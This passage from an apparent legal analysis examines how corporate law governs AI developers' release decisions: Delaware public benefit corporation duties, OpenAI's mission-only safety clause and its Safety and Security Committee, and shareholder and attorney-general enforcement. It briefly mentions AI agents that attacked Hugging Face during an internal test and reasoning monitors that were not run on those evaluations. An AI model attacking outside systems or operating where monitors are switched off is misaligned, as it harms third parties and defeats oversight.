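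Cook was less sure about the standard of review. Delaware judges review sales of control under "enhanced scrutiny", which is stricter than the business judgment rule and asks whether the directors acted reasonably. Cook thought selling a PBC creates some of the same temptations for directors as selling any other company. A court might therefore apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He left the question undecided because the safe harbour was enough to end the case.

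It was for the investors to allege facts showing that the committee fell outside the safe harbour. They had conceded that its members were disinterested, which left two conditions:

- *Informed.* The statute does not define this word. Cook did not decide whether a claimant must show gross negligence or only that the directors' efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable. The investors admitted that they could not show gross negligence. On the easier test they still lost, because their complaint was about the search for a better price, which concerns only one of the three interests.
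- *Not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.* Cook treated this as a question of waste, an old doctrine about directors who give the company's property away. He quoted an earlier ruling that the company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower had received money it urgently needed.

The investors argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they first made this argument in a brief rather than in their complaint, and they had no facts to support it. Cook noted that they could have used their right to inspect the company's records before suing but chose not to.

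The claim against the lenders also failed. A defendant can be liable for helping directors breach their duties only if there was a breach, and under section 365(b) the committee had satisfied its duties. An exculpation clause does not protect third parties in this way, because it removes the directors' liability for damages but not the breach itself. If a large investor pressed an AI developer's board to release a dangerous model, the safe harbour could protect the investor as well as the board.

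### What the ruling leaves open

Drakes Landing was about shareholders' money. Nobody claimed that the deal was bad for MPower's students or that the committee had neglected them, so Cook did not have to say what balancing involves or what happens to a board that gives the public no weight. Cooley points out that the directors won because nobody had properly alleged a failure to balance, and that their records did not show they had balanced anything.

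Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their prediction is reasonable, but Cook is a trial judge, and the Delaware Supreme Court could read section 365 differently.

Cook's treatment of "informed" could matter a great deal to an AI developer. He wrote that claimants must allege facts suggesting that directors had failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". This could mean that ignorance of any one interest takes a board outside the safe harbour, or that the claimant has to show ignorance of all three. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes the requirement in terms closer to the second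 reading. That reading also fits the result, since the investors had alleged that the directors were ignorant of one interest and lost.

On the second reading, a board that studied the revenue forecasts but never opened the safety report might count as informed. That would make little sense, because directors can't balance an interest they know nothing about. A later judge could avoid this result by limiting Cook's remark to claimants who complain only about price.

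The waste test is also a poor fit for decisions that endanger outsiders, because it compares what the company gave with what it got and leaves out harm to other people. Still, the wording of section 365(b) closely follows older cases on waste, which supports Cook's reading. A claimant could reply that those cases refer to a *business* person who thinks the company got a fair exchange, while section 365(b) refers to any person who would approve the decision. An ordinary person asked to approve the release of a dangerous model would surely consider the people it might kill.

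"PBC" enhanced scrutiny would probably not help such a claimant even if a court adopted it. Cook suggested it for changes of control, and releasing a model does not change who controls the company.

### The release case at a company with Anthropic's purpose

Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (ailabwatch, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*). The 2021 version referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison 2026, citing copies of the company's Delaware filings). The newer wording makes it easier to argue that avoiding a catastrophe is part of the company's purpose.

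However, Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI, as well as to do so responsibly. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who agrees could honestly believe that releasing a strong new model serves the public benefit.

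Suppose the developer in the release case has the same purpose. On the safety team's figures, release would on average leave shareholders $2.5 billion better off and outsiders $25 billion worse off, before counting any benefit outsiders got from the model, such as faster medical research. If balancing meant adding these sums, release would be justified only if that benefit was worth more than $22.5 billion.

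Section 365(a) does not require directors to total the expected harms and benefits of a decision. Suppose a director accepts the 0.5% estimate, values the benefit to outsiders at $10 billion and votes for release because she gives shareholders' interests more weight. She was informed, so if she had no conflict of interest, the safe harbour protects her, even though many people would think she had balanced the interests badly.

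It also protects a colleague who votes for caution. In the earlier example of a six-month delay that left shareholders $2 billion worse off on average, an ordinary corporation's directors had to justify the delay by some benefit to the company. Directors of this PBC can record in the minutes that the delay is bad for shareholders and that they chose it to protect the public.

A board that never opened the safety report would be in a weaker position. If "informed" covers each of the three interests, the directors would lose the safe harbour, though subsection (c) and the exculpation clause would still protect them from damages. The shareholder's main remedy would be a court order before the release, so she would have to find out in time. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL, which makes it less likely that its directors would have no information about the danger.

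Under subsection (c), a chief executive who owned $10 billion of shares would not have a conflict of interest for that reason alone. She probably would have one if her contract promised her a $50 million bonus for launching the model by March, because other shareholders would not receive the bonus. She would then lose both the safe harbour and the protection of subsection (c). The other directors would not automatically lose these protections, because section 365(b) applies to each director's own decision.

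### A decision that no sensible person would approve

Directors who are fully informed and have no conflict of interest can lose the safe harbour only under its last condition. If that condition sets the same standard as the legal test for waste, it is hard to think of a decision bad enough to fail it.

Even a much more dangerous model might not be enough. If the safety team put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and every director agreed, the shareholders' expected loss would be $100 billion, twenty times the $5 billion that release would earn, and outsiders' expected loss would be $1 trillion. But the company would still receive the $5 billion, so it would not "literally" get nothing.

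A claimant would prefer another formula that Cook cited, from Glazer v Zapata (1993). Under it, an exchange is wasteful if it is so one-sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company had received adequate consideration. Risking $100 billion to earn $5 billion might be waste under that test. But this argument relies on the danger to shareholders, so the trillion dollars of harm to everyone else would not help the claimant unless a court abandoned the waste reading.

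The board would be certain to fall outside the safe harbour only if it did something like send a stranger, at his request, a copy of a model that it knew could help a novice build a biological weapon. It would have to send the copy without payment, a licence or any agreement about how he would use it, and the company would have to gain no customers, publicity or research.

Small changes to the facts could bring the decision back within legal limits. If the stranger were a professor who had promised to share his results, the company would have received something in return. If the board published the model free of charge to attract software developers, as companies often do, it would have a commercial strategy. A real board is unlikely to behave like the one that wrote to the stranger. If it wanted to release a very dangerous model, it would be far more likely to dispute the 20% figure than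 to accept it.

Directors are more likely to lose protection by breaking the law. Section 365 governs how directors weigh competing interests and does not authorise them to disobey other statutes. The rule in Massey, that directors may not knowingly cause the company to act illegally, should therefore also apply to a PBC.

### Is the duty only symbolic?

The duty is arguably symbolic, since the people it is meant to help cannot enforce it. Shareholders can, but they are more likely to complain about lost profit, as MPower's did, than about danger to strangers. If they do complain about danger, an informed board is almost certain to win. *Public Benefit Corporations*, a law journal article, goes further. Addressing companies that hope to use the form for activism, it argues that the charge to pursue a public benefit "is not superior" to directors' responsibility for the company's value.

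Anthropic's share offering prompted similar doubts. In the news report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is written to attract investors, so it is weak evidence of how the board would vote. Still, section 365 would not require the board to bear those costs.

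Defenders of the PBC form reply that it was meant to protect cautious directors. A speaker from Anthropic gave an example in STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a talk at Stanford. The company would hold back a future model, "Claude 7", if it was not sure the model was safe enough. The speaker said unhappy shareholders would be a bigger risk at a traditional company, and called this "not perfect" but "a nice protection".

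The protection adds little to everyday decisions, because the business judgment rule already lets ordinary directors delay a model for commercial reasons. It matters more when a company is for sale. Suppose one bidder offers $600 billion in cash for a developer and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $570 billion and would keep the team. Under Revlon, an ordinary board would have to take the higher bid if both were equally certain to go through. After Drakes Landing, a PBC's board can choose the lower one. This matters less at Anthropic, where the founders and the trust already hold enough votes to make an unwelcome takeover very difficult.

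The symbolic argument also does not account for the last words of subsection (c), which let a company choose stricter liability. Its charter could provide that a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty. The exculpation clause would then no longer protect directors who failed to balance, and the company would find it harder to pay their legal costs. In the release case, a shareholder could seek damages from the directors who never opened the safety report.

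Even this would leave the safe harbour in place, because subsection (b) has no equivalent words about the charter. Directors who read the report and voted for release would still have satisfied their duties. The stricter charter would mainly give directors a reason to inform themselves and avoid conflicts. It might also deter some good candidates from joining the board. OpenAI has instead adopted a charter term that changes what its directors may consider when they decide questions of safety.

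## OpenAI's rule that safety decisions consider only the mission

The charter of OpenAI Group PBC requires its directors to consider only the company's mission when they deal with "safety and security issues". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

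The clause came out of negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Attorneys general supervise charities such as OpenAI's parent, so OpenAI wanted them to agree not to oppose its restructuring. The words quoted above come from a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, in which the California Attorney General (2025), Rob Bonta, agreed not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same rule among the commitments she obtained.

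OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, was much weaker. The nonprofit would have run charitable projects and had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The coalition says the final clause is in Article III of the charter, which sets out the company's public benefit. OpenAI Group cannot amend that article without the Foundation's written approval.

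### Leaving money out

Section 365 lets directors give shareholders' money little weight. The mission-only clause makes them give it none.

At a PBC with an ordinary charter, the safe harbour would protect the director who accepted the safety team's 0.5% estimate, thought the model would bring outsiders $10 billion of benefits, and voted for release because she gave shareholders more weight. At OpenAI she would have broken the clause, because the shareholders' gain does not count there. The $10 billion benefit is smaller than the expected loss of $25 billion, so on her own figures release does not serve the mission.

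The clause also removes some reasons for caution. OpenAI's directors are not supposed to consider the $500 billion that shareholders could lose in a catastrophe, except to the extent that the company's collapse would harm the mission.

The clause does not quite require directors to prioritize safety, although Bonta announced that the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The mission is to benefit humanity, so a director may count the people a new model might cure as well as those it might kill. If she valued the benefits at $30 billion instead of $10 billion, she could vote for release without changing her estimate of the risk.

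The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety because neither board's mission explicitly mentions safety. The clause partly addresses this concern by making safety decisions subject to a special rule, but it doesn't limit the risk that directors may accept for humanity's sake.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the business on these questions. It was set up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Bret Taylor as chair and Sam Altman as a member, according to OpenAI (2024). The nonprofit's board set out the committee's present powers in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee.

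Under the memorandum, the committee remains part of the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the business's board. He can attend all of that board's meetings as an observer and receives the directors' regular papers and anything else they get about safety and security.

The Foundation and the business must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. For example, if the company had decided in advance that any risk below 1% was acceptable, the committee could still block the release of a model with a 0.5% risk.

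On paper this is a stronger safeguard than the mission-only clause, because the committee can disagree with the business's directors without having to prove that they thought about money. Its members owe their duties as Foundation directors to the mission and the public.

An approval right also works better than a power to halt, because it makes the business go to the committee first, while a committee that can only halt things relies on somebody telling it that there is something to halt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, not a release. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", so it could probably have ordered changes to the test, but it is unclear whether OpenAI needed its approval to run one. The memorandum defines the approval right partly by "current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not explained what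 that practice was.

### Mixed motives

Suppose a director of OpenAI Group votes to release a model mainly because it will speed up medical research, but also because it will earn $5 billion. Read literally, the clause makes this a breach, because it forbids directors to *consider* shareholders' financial interests, even if those interests don't change their vote.

A judge might hesitate to find that a passing thought about profit breaks the rule. Every director knows that a successful model makes money and cannot forget it while deciding, so almost any release would be open to challenge. A judge could instead ask whether the prospect of profit influenced a director's decision, or whether she would have voted the same way without it.

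The rule is also hard to apply because a release is both a commercial decision and a safety decision. The rule could mean that directors must ignore money only while deciding whether the model is safe enough, and can then consider it when choosing whether and when to launch. On a stricter reading, they must ignore money throughout the whole decision.

The first reading is more practical, and a board could follow it by holding two separate discussions. But much then depends on what the board counts as "safe enough". It might accept a 0.5% chance of catastrophe without weighing it against any benefit to humanity, then release the model for the revenue. On the stricter reading, the board would have to find that release was better for humanity than waiting.

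The best evidence against the directors would be their own board papers. If a paper on a safety decision included a sales forecast, they would have to explain why. A careful company would leave the forecast out, but the directors could still remember it when making the decision.

### Revenue as a means to the mission

A director might say she doesn't care about shareholders, but OpenAI needs the $5 billion to stay ahead of more careless rivals. The clause mentions "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" but not revenue. If she wants the money for safety research or computers, and believes these will benefit humanity, she is arguably considering only the mission.

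OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar connection in a December 2026 memo to staff. He said revenue would be the company's most important business metric and that it "helps pay for the research and compute" needed to make AI cheaper and more widely available, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He also told staff to resist commercial pressures that interfered with the mission. The memo concerned business priorities rather than the safety of a particular model, so it is not evidence of a breach. But a director who agreed with it could sincerely bring revenue into a safety discussion.

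Suppose that releasing the model adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, that its only benefit is the extra revenue, and that a catastrophe caused by a rival would be as bad as one caused by OpenAI. Release is then good for humanity only if the revenue reduces the risk from other developers by more than 0.5 points, for example from 10% to 9.4%. Nobody can measure such an effect, so it would be very hard to prove that the director did not believe in it.

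A judge could still test her sincerity by asking whether she found out what the company would spend the money on. If the plan was to return it to shareholders, her argument fails. The judge could also ask whether she would have said the same about a model with a 5% risk. Every profitable model brings in revenue, so if that were always a good enough reason, the clause would exclude nothing.

A claimant could also quote the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. The memorandum requires the business to publish it as a description of how it will carry out the mission. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. That promise is hard to reconcile with a belief that the mission always requires OpenAI to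 build it first. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.

The Foundation's finances raise the same problem. It held 26% of the business at the restructuring and funds work such as curing diseases, so a higher share price also helps its charitable work. In the release case, its 26% share of the shareholders' average gain of $2.5 billion would be $650 million. The clause seems to exclude this gain too, because the Foundation is a stockholder. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and might bias the committee.

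### Decisions that nobody calls safety decisions

In January the chief executive moves half of the testing team to a product launch and schedules the next model's release for March. The board approves both as part of the budget, and nobody mentions safety. By March the team has finished only half its tests, so its estimate of the risk is little better than a guess.

It is unclear whether the clause applied in January. The words "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" are broad enough to cover any decision with an obvious effect on safety, but a judge would probably read them more narrowly. It is difficult to say how narrowly. Most large decisions about hiring, computers and launch dates have some effect on safety. If all of them counted, directors could hardly ever balance shareholders' interests, and OpenAI would not have needed a clause limited to safety.

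Under the memorandum, the issues include all actions and decisions of the committee's members acting in that role. "Include" implies that there are others, so the business cannot avoid the clause merely by keeping something from the committee. OpenAI has not otherwise explained publicly how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish the contract that gives the committee its approval right, which might clarify the meaning. The coalition also regrets that the clause does not explicitly cover other areas where profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

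Many important choices never reach a board. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that monitors that read the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations" that led to the Hugging Face attack. If an engineer had left them off to save money, that would not obviously have broken the clause, because it restricts what *directors* consider. The committee could deal with this by requiring monitors on every test, but only if it knew that some tests were running without them.

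### What still depends on belief

The mission-only clause is easier to enforce than a pure good-faith belief test in one respect. A claimant can win by showing that a director considered something forbidden, even if the director sincerely thought the release was also good for humanity. A message such as "we can't miss this quarter's target" might be enough.

Under the rule, an OpenAI director also cannot defend a dangerous release, as an English director could, by arguing that it was good for shareholders. If she had told colleagues that the model would do humanity more harm than good, she would have no lawful reason to vote to release it.

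But directors must still judge for themselves whether a release serves the mission, and their beliefs about AI can differ enormously. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, thinks that a loss of control over AI could kill most people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model. Another director might put it close to zero, and the two could vote in opposite ways on the same release while both complying with the clause.

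Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty to something as broad as "humanity" can restrain anyone. This is a good objection to using the mission as a guide, since almost any plan for AI can be described as good for humanity. It is a weaker objection to the ban on considering shareholders' financial interests, which is much more specific. The clause mainly rules out one reason for a decision and gives directors less guidance on what to decide.

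The directors' belief matters again when the clause's scope is unclear. Suppose they honestly thought that January's budget was not a safety issue and chose it because it was cheaper. The charter's meaning is a legal question, so a judge could rule that they were wrong. But the judge would be unlikely to find bad faith, because the directors did not knowingly ignore the clause.

### Does section 365 still protect the directors?

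The clause is hard to reconcile with section 365(a), which requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. An investor who lost money because the board stopped a release could argue that a charter cannot cancel a statutory duty.

OpenAI can reasonably answer that the clause is consistent with section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, as the memorandum describes it. Under that section, the board runs the company except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Section 365 also sets no weights for the three interests, and directors can still balance them in decisions unrelated to safety. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain assumed that a PBC's charter could change its directors' default duties. That assumption is probably right, but no Delaware court appears to have decided the point.

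The safe harbour in section 365(b) applies to decisions that involve the balancing duty. If the clause forbids directors to balance, a claimant could argue that the safe harbour does not apply. The directors would reply that the clause only specifies how they must balance, by giving the mission all the weight, so the safe harbour still protects them.

The claimant's reading fits the words better. Otherwise, a director who knowingly relied on a forbidden reason would be protected merely because she had read the papers and had no conflict of interest, and the clause would be of almost no use in court. Subsection (c) should not protect her either, because it concerns failures to balance. Knowingly disobeying the charter is close to consciously disregarding a known duty, which an exculpation clause does not cover.

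Even then, a claim for damages might recover nothing, because a release that earned $5 billion would leave the company with a profit. A court order before the release would again be the more useful remedy.

### Has OpenAI followed the rules?

The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

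This sworn evidence makes it hard to call the committee a pure formality. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and it is not public which models were delayed or why. The requests may also have come before October 2025, when the mission-only clause took effect. The lack of resistance could mean that the business respects the committee, or that the delays were short and did the business little harm.

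In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each of its commitments. These are some of the ratings:

| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The committee has an approval right | Presumed compliant | No sign of a breach, but the contract is not public |
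| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The business gives the Foundation the resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Deadline of late October |
| The business reports every year on its mission | To be determined | First report not yet published |

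The first rating goes further than the evidence. OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the attack suggests that its precautions were poor, but a company can be careless even if its directors never considered shareholders' financial interests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta has since blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". If he can prove that the directors shared those priorities, the case for a breach of the clause will be much stronger.

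The complaint about staff is more convincing. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company that constantly tests new models. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants, but found no public evidence that it had hired anyone to support oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

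The Foundation could staff the committee without paying for it. Under the memorandum, the business must provide the staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. So if the committee has no staff, the Foundation's directors are at least partly responsible.

Most of those directors also sit on the business's board. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. That is a fair reason in an ordinary group of companies, but the Foundation is meant to be able to stop the business. A director who has just approved the business's sales plan may find it hard to ignore that plan when making a safety decision. The business's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide the annual training that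 the memorandum requires these directors to have on their separate duties.

Other shareholders can also remove the business's directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any year. At the restructuring, a two-thirds vote would have required about 90% of the shares that the Foundation did not own. Investors are therefore unlikely to be able to remove a director for taking the clause seriously, at least until the Foundation's stake shrinks.

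OpenAI says it puts safety ahead of money when it has to. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company says that its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost". One would expect this if its directors were obeying the clause, but also if the company were worried about lawsuits and its reputation. OpenAI adds that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. The clause allows directors to worry about rivals because a careless rival might endanger people, but not because it might take OpenAI's customers.

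#### The October deadlines

OpenAI filled the second Foundation-only seat about seven weeks before the deadline, when the Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the committee but be only a non-voting observer on the business's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

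California's wording may have required a little more. Under it, at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in 2025, that person should have left the business's board, and Christiano, a newcomer, would not count. Delaware's version requires two Foundation directors who are not on the business's board, and OpenAI now has them. Christiano's independence and expertise probably matter more to the committee than this difference in wording.

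The annual report on the mission does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The memorandum requires fully public reports "at least annually" but gives no date, so OpenAI could argue that the first is not yet late. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how OpenAI defines a safety issue, when the committee has used its powers, and what the committee knew about the incidents that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the directors follow the clause.

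## Who can enforce these duties

If OpenAI's directors broke the mission-only clause tomorrow, OpenAI Group's board would normally have to decide whether to sue its own members.

Companies do sometimes sue their directors once somebody else has taken charge. Liquidators pursued the claims in both Regentcrest and HLC Environmental, and a liquidator doesn't need any shareholder's support. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer in the release case, its liquidator could pursue the directors for the benefit of creditors, including injured people with claims against the company. But the claim would come after the catastrophe, too late to stop the release, and the directors could pay for only a tiny part of $5 trillion of damage.

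### English shareholders

A shareholder with a single share can start a derivative claim in England. Under section 260 of the Companies Act, the claim must concern a director's negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust. It can cover an act the director has only proposed, so a shareholder could sue before a developer releases a model. She could also sue over events before she bought her share.

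A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf needs a judge's permission to continue, which is decided in two stages under sections 261 and 263. The judge first reads her papers and dismisses the claim unless they show a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if the other side had no answer to it. ClientEarth's claim against Shell failed at this stage. If a claim passes, the company can give its own evidence at a hearing. The judge must then refuse permission if a director following section 172 would not continue the claim, or if the shareholders authorised the act beforehand or have since approved it. Otherwise the judge has discretion, and considers factors such as the shareholder's good faith and the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the dispute. Sections 262 and 264 let a shareholder apply to take over a claim that the company or another shareholder has started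 but is not pursuing properly.

The section 172 question would be a serious obstacle in the release case. The judge would ask whether a director who wanted the company to succeed would spend its money on this lawsuit. Before any catastrophe, the company has lost nothing and stands to earn $5 billion, so most directors would not sue. The answer might differ if the chief executive had hidden the power-grid test, because a board has good reason to act against an executive who deceives it. But that board could dismiss him without going to court.

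Google DeepMind's only shareholder is Alphabet, so nobody else can use these sections against its directors. Lord Briggs, then a High Court judge, held in 2013 that a parent company's shareholder can sometimes sue on a subsidiary's behalf under older judge-made rules. The shareholder would have to show that wrongdoers controlled the parent and were preventing it from suing.

A shareholder does not need the court's permission to bring an unfair prejudice petition under section 994, as Saxon Woods did against Costa. She must show unfair harm to her interests as a shareholder, and she can challenge a proposed act as well as a past one. Section 996 lets the judge make almost any order he thinks fit. Judges usually order the respondent to buy the petitioner's shares, as in Costa's case, but a judge could also order the company not to release a model.

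A petitioner would find it hard to prove harm, because release leaves shareholders $2.5 billion better off on average even if the safety team is right. Her case would be stronger if the company's articles required an outside test before any model was released, because breaking the terms on which people invested is a typical form of unfairness. At a listed company she would probably need a written term like that. Judges rarely enforce informal understandings at listed companies, since investors buy their shares on the strength of published documents.

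### Delaware shareholders

A Delaware shareholder does not need permission to bring a derivative claim, but she must first either ask the board to sue or plead specific facts showing that asking would be futile. In United Food and Commercial Workers v Zuckerberg (2021), a case about Facebook, the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to assess each director separately. A director cannot consider the request fairly if she gained a significant personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depends on someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. The shareholder need not ask the board if any of these is true of at least half its directors.

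On a board of seven, that means four directors. An exculpation clause makes this much harder to show, because directors who were only careless do not face a substantial likelihood of liability. If they also had nothing personal to gain from the release, the judge would let them decide whether to sue. If the shareholder asks them to sue and they refuse, the business judgment rule protects the refusal.

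A shareholder who sues must also have owned shares when the alleged wrong took place and must keep them while the case lasts. Someone who bought shares in a Delaware developer after a disaster could not sue over the decision that caused it.

#### Access to company records

Under section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records before they sue. Judges had sometimes let them see emails as well as formal documents, but in March 2025 the legislature narrowed the right to a list of mostly formal records, including board minutes, annual accounts and papers given to the board in connection with its actions.

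These are often the right records for an oversight claim, since the shareholder has to show that a warning reached the directors. But on a strict reading, the words "action it took" might exclude a warning that the board received and did nothing about. She would then have to rely on the minutes to mention it.

A claim under the mission-only clause would be hurt more. An executive who told another that "we can't miss this quarter's target" would probably do so in a chat. To obtain that message before suing, the shareholder would have to show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was necessary and essential to her purpose, which would be hard to do without knowing that the message exists.

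#### The threshold for balancing claims

Shareholders who sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty must also satisfy section 367, which requires them to together hold at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing greatly changed this threshold. The company was worth $965 billion after its last private funding round, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, so before the listing a 2% stake was worth about $19.3 billion. Amazon and Google were probably among the few shareholders that could reach it, since The Tech Portal values each of their stakes at more than $100 billion at the later offering price. Neither was likely to sue. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion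 on Amazon's, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, so both benefit when it trains and sells more models.

Since 19 November 2026, a shareholder has needed only $2 million of shares to sue. At the offering price of $83, that was about 24,100 shares. A small investment fund or an AI safety charity with a rich donor could hold that many, and the charity would still own the shares after the case. If the 2% rule still applied, even a co-founder could not have sued alone. Based on The Tech Portal's figures, 2% was about 265 million shares at the offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the largest personal holding among the co-founders at about 245 million.

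OpenAI Group is not listed, so its shareholders still need a 2% stake to sue. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft both qualified comfortably.

The threshold applies only to claims to enforce the balancing duty, and a shareholder with one share can bring an oversight claim. A shareholder who accused OpenAI's directors of breaking the mission-only clause would argue that she was enforcing the charter. OpenAI could reply that the clause is just a special rule about balancing, so she would need the $17 billion stake. Whether the safe harbour protects the directors depends on the same question, so she would probably face both obstacles or neither.

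### Texas

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation, and Texas gave directors much more protection in May 2025. A listed Texas company can now require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares, alone or together, to bring a derivative claim. Tesla adopted the full 3% almost immediately. The Tech Portal values SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, so under the same rule its shareholders would need about $53 billion of shares, alone or together, to bring a claim.

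A Texas claimant also has more to prove. The new law wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. To overcome it, a shareholder must show that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. A board that knowingly skipped a test required by statute would therefore be exposed to liability in Texas too. The outcome is less clear for directors who consciously ignored warnings about a dangerous but lawful model. Delaware treats that as disloyalty, but a Texas judge would have to decide whether it was intentional misconduct. Texas shareholders also generally cannot inspect emails and text messages.

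These are the smallest holdings that would let somebody start a case, using the valuations above:

| Company | Type of claim | Smallest holding |
|---|---|---|
| An English company | Derivative claim or unfair prejudice petition | One share |
| Alphabet or Meta | Derivative claim | One share |
| Anthropic before its listing | Balancing claim | About $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic since its listing | Balancing claim | $2 million |
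| OpenAI Group | Balancing claim | About $17 billion |
| SpaceX | Derivative claim | About $53 billion, if it adopted the 3% maximum |

### How often shareholders sue

Shareholders of public companies rarely sue directors, even where owning one share is enough to bring a claim. In *Private Enforcement of Corporate Law*, Armour, Black, Cheffins and Nolan (2009) looked for lawsuits accusing public company directors of breaching their duties. They found almost none in British court filings from 2004 to 2006. In US court decisions from 2000 to 2007, they found that only a small percentage of public companies had faced a claim contested enough to produce a reported opinion, and that judges had dismissed a substantial fraction of those claims.

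The study's British data predate sections 260 to 264, which took effect in October 2007, and its American data predate the revival of oversight claims in 2019. The study also counted reported opinions, which miss cases that settled early, so it probably understates how often American directors were sued.

Legal costs partly explain the difference between the countries. An English claimant who loses normally pays the other side's lawyers as well as her own. American shareholders' lawyers usually work for a share of what they recover, so they look for large, measurable losses. Few of them would be interested in a model release that has so far made money and hurt nobody. Armour and his co-authors also found that Britain had some substitutes for lawsuits, especially in takeovers, where a panel of experts enforces the rules during a bid. No similar body supervises a board deciding whether to release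 a model.

### Attorneys general

Charities have no shareholders, so usually only a charity's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over breaches of its directors' duties, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. This gives the attorneys general of California and Delaware a power over the OpenAI Foundation that they do not have over Alphabet or Meta. A single dissenting Foundation director could also sue.

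Attorneys general can ask a judge to remove a charity's directors, stop a transaction or recover misused assets. They must show a breach, and an honest mistake is not normally enough. They can gather evidence more easily than shareholders because they can demand documents during an investigation without owning shares or knowing in advance which messages matter.

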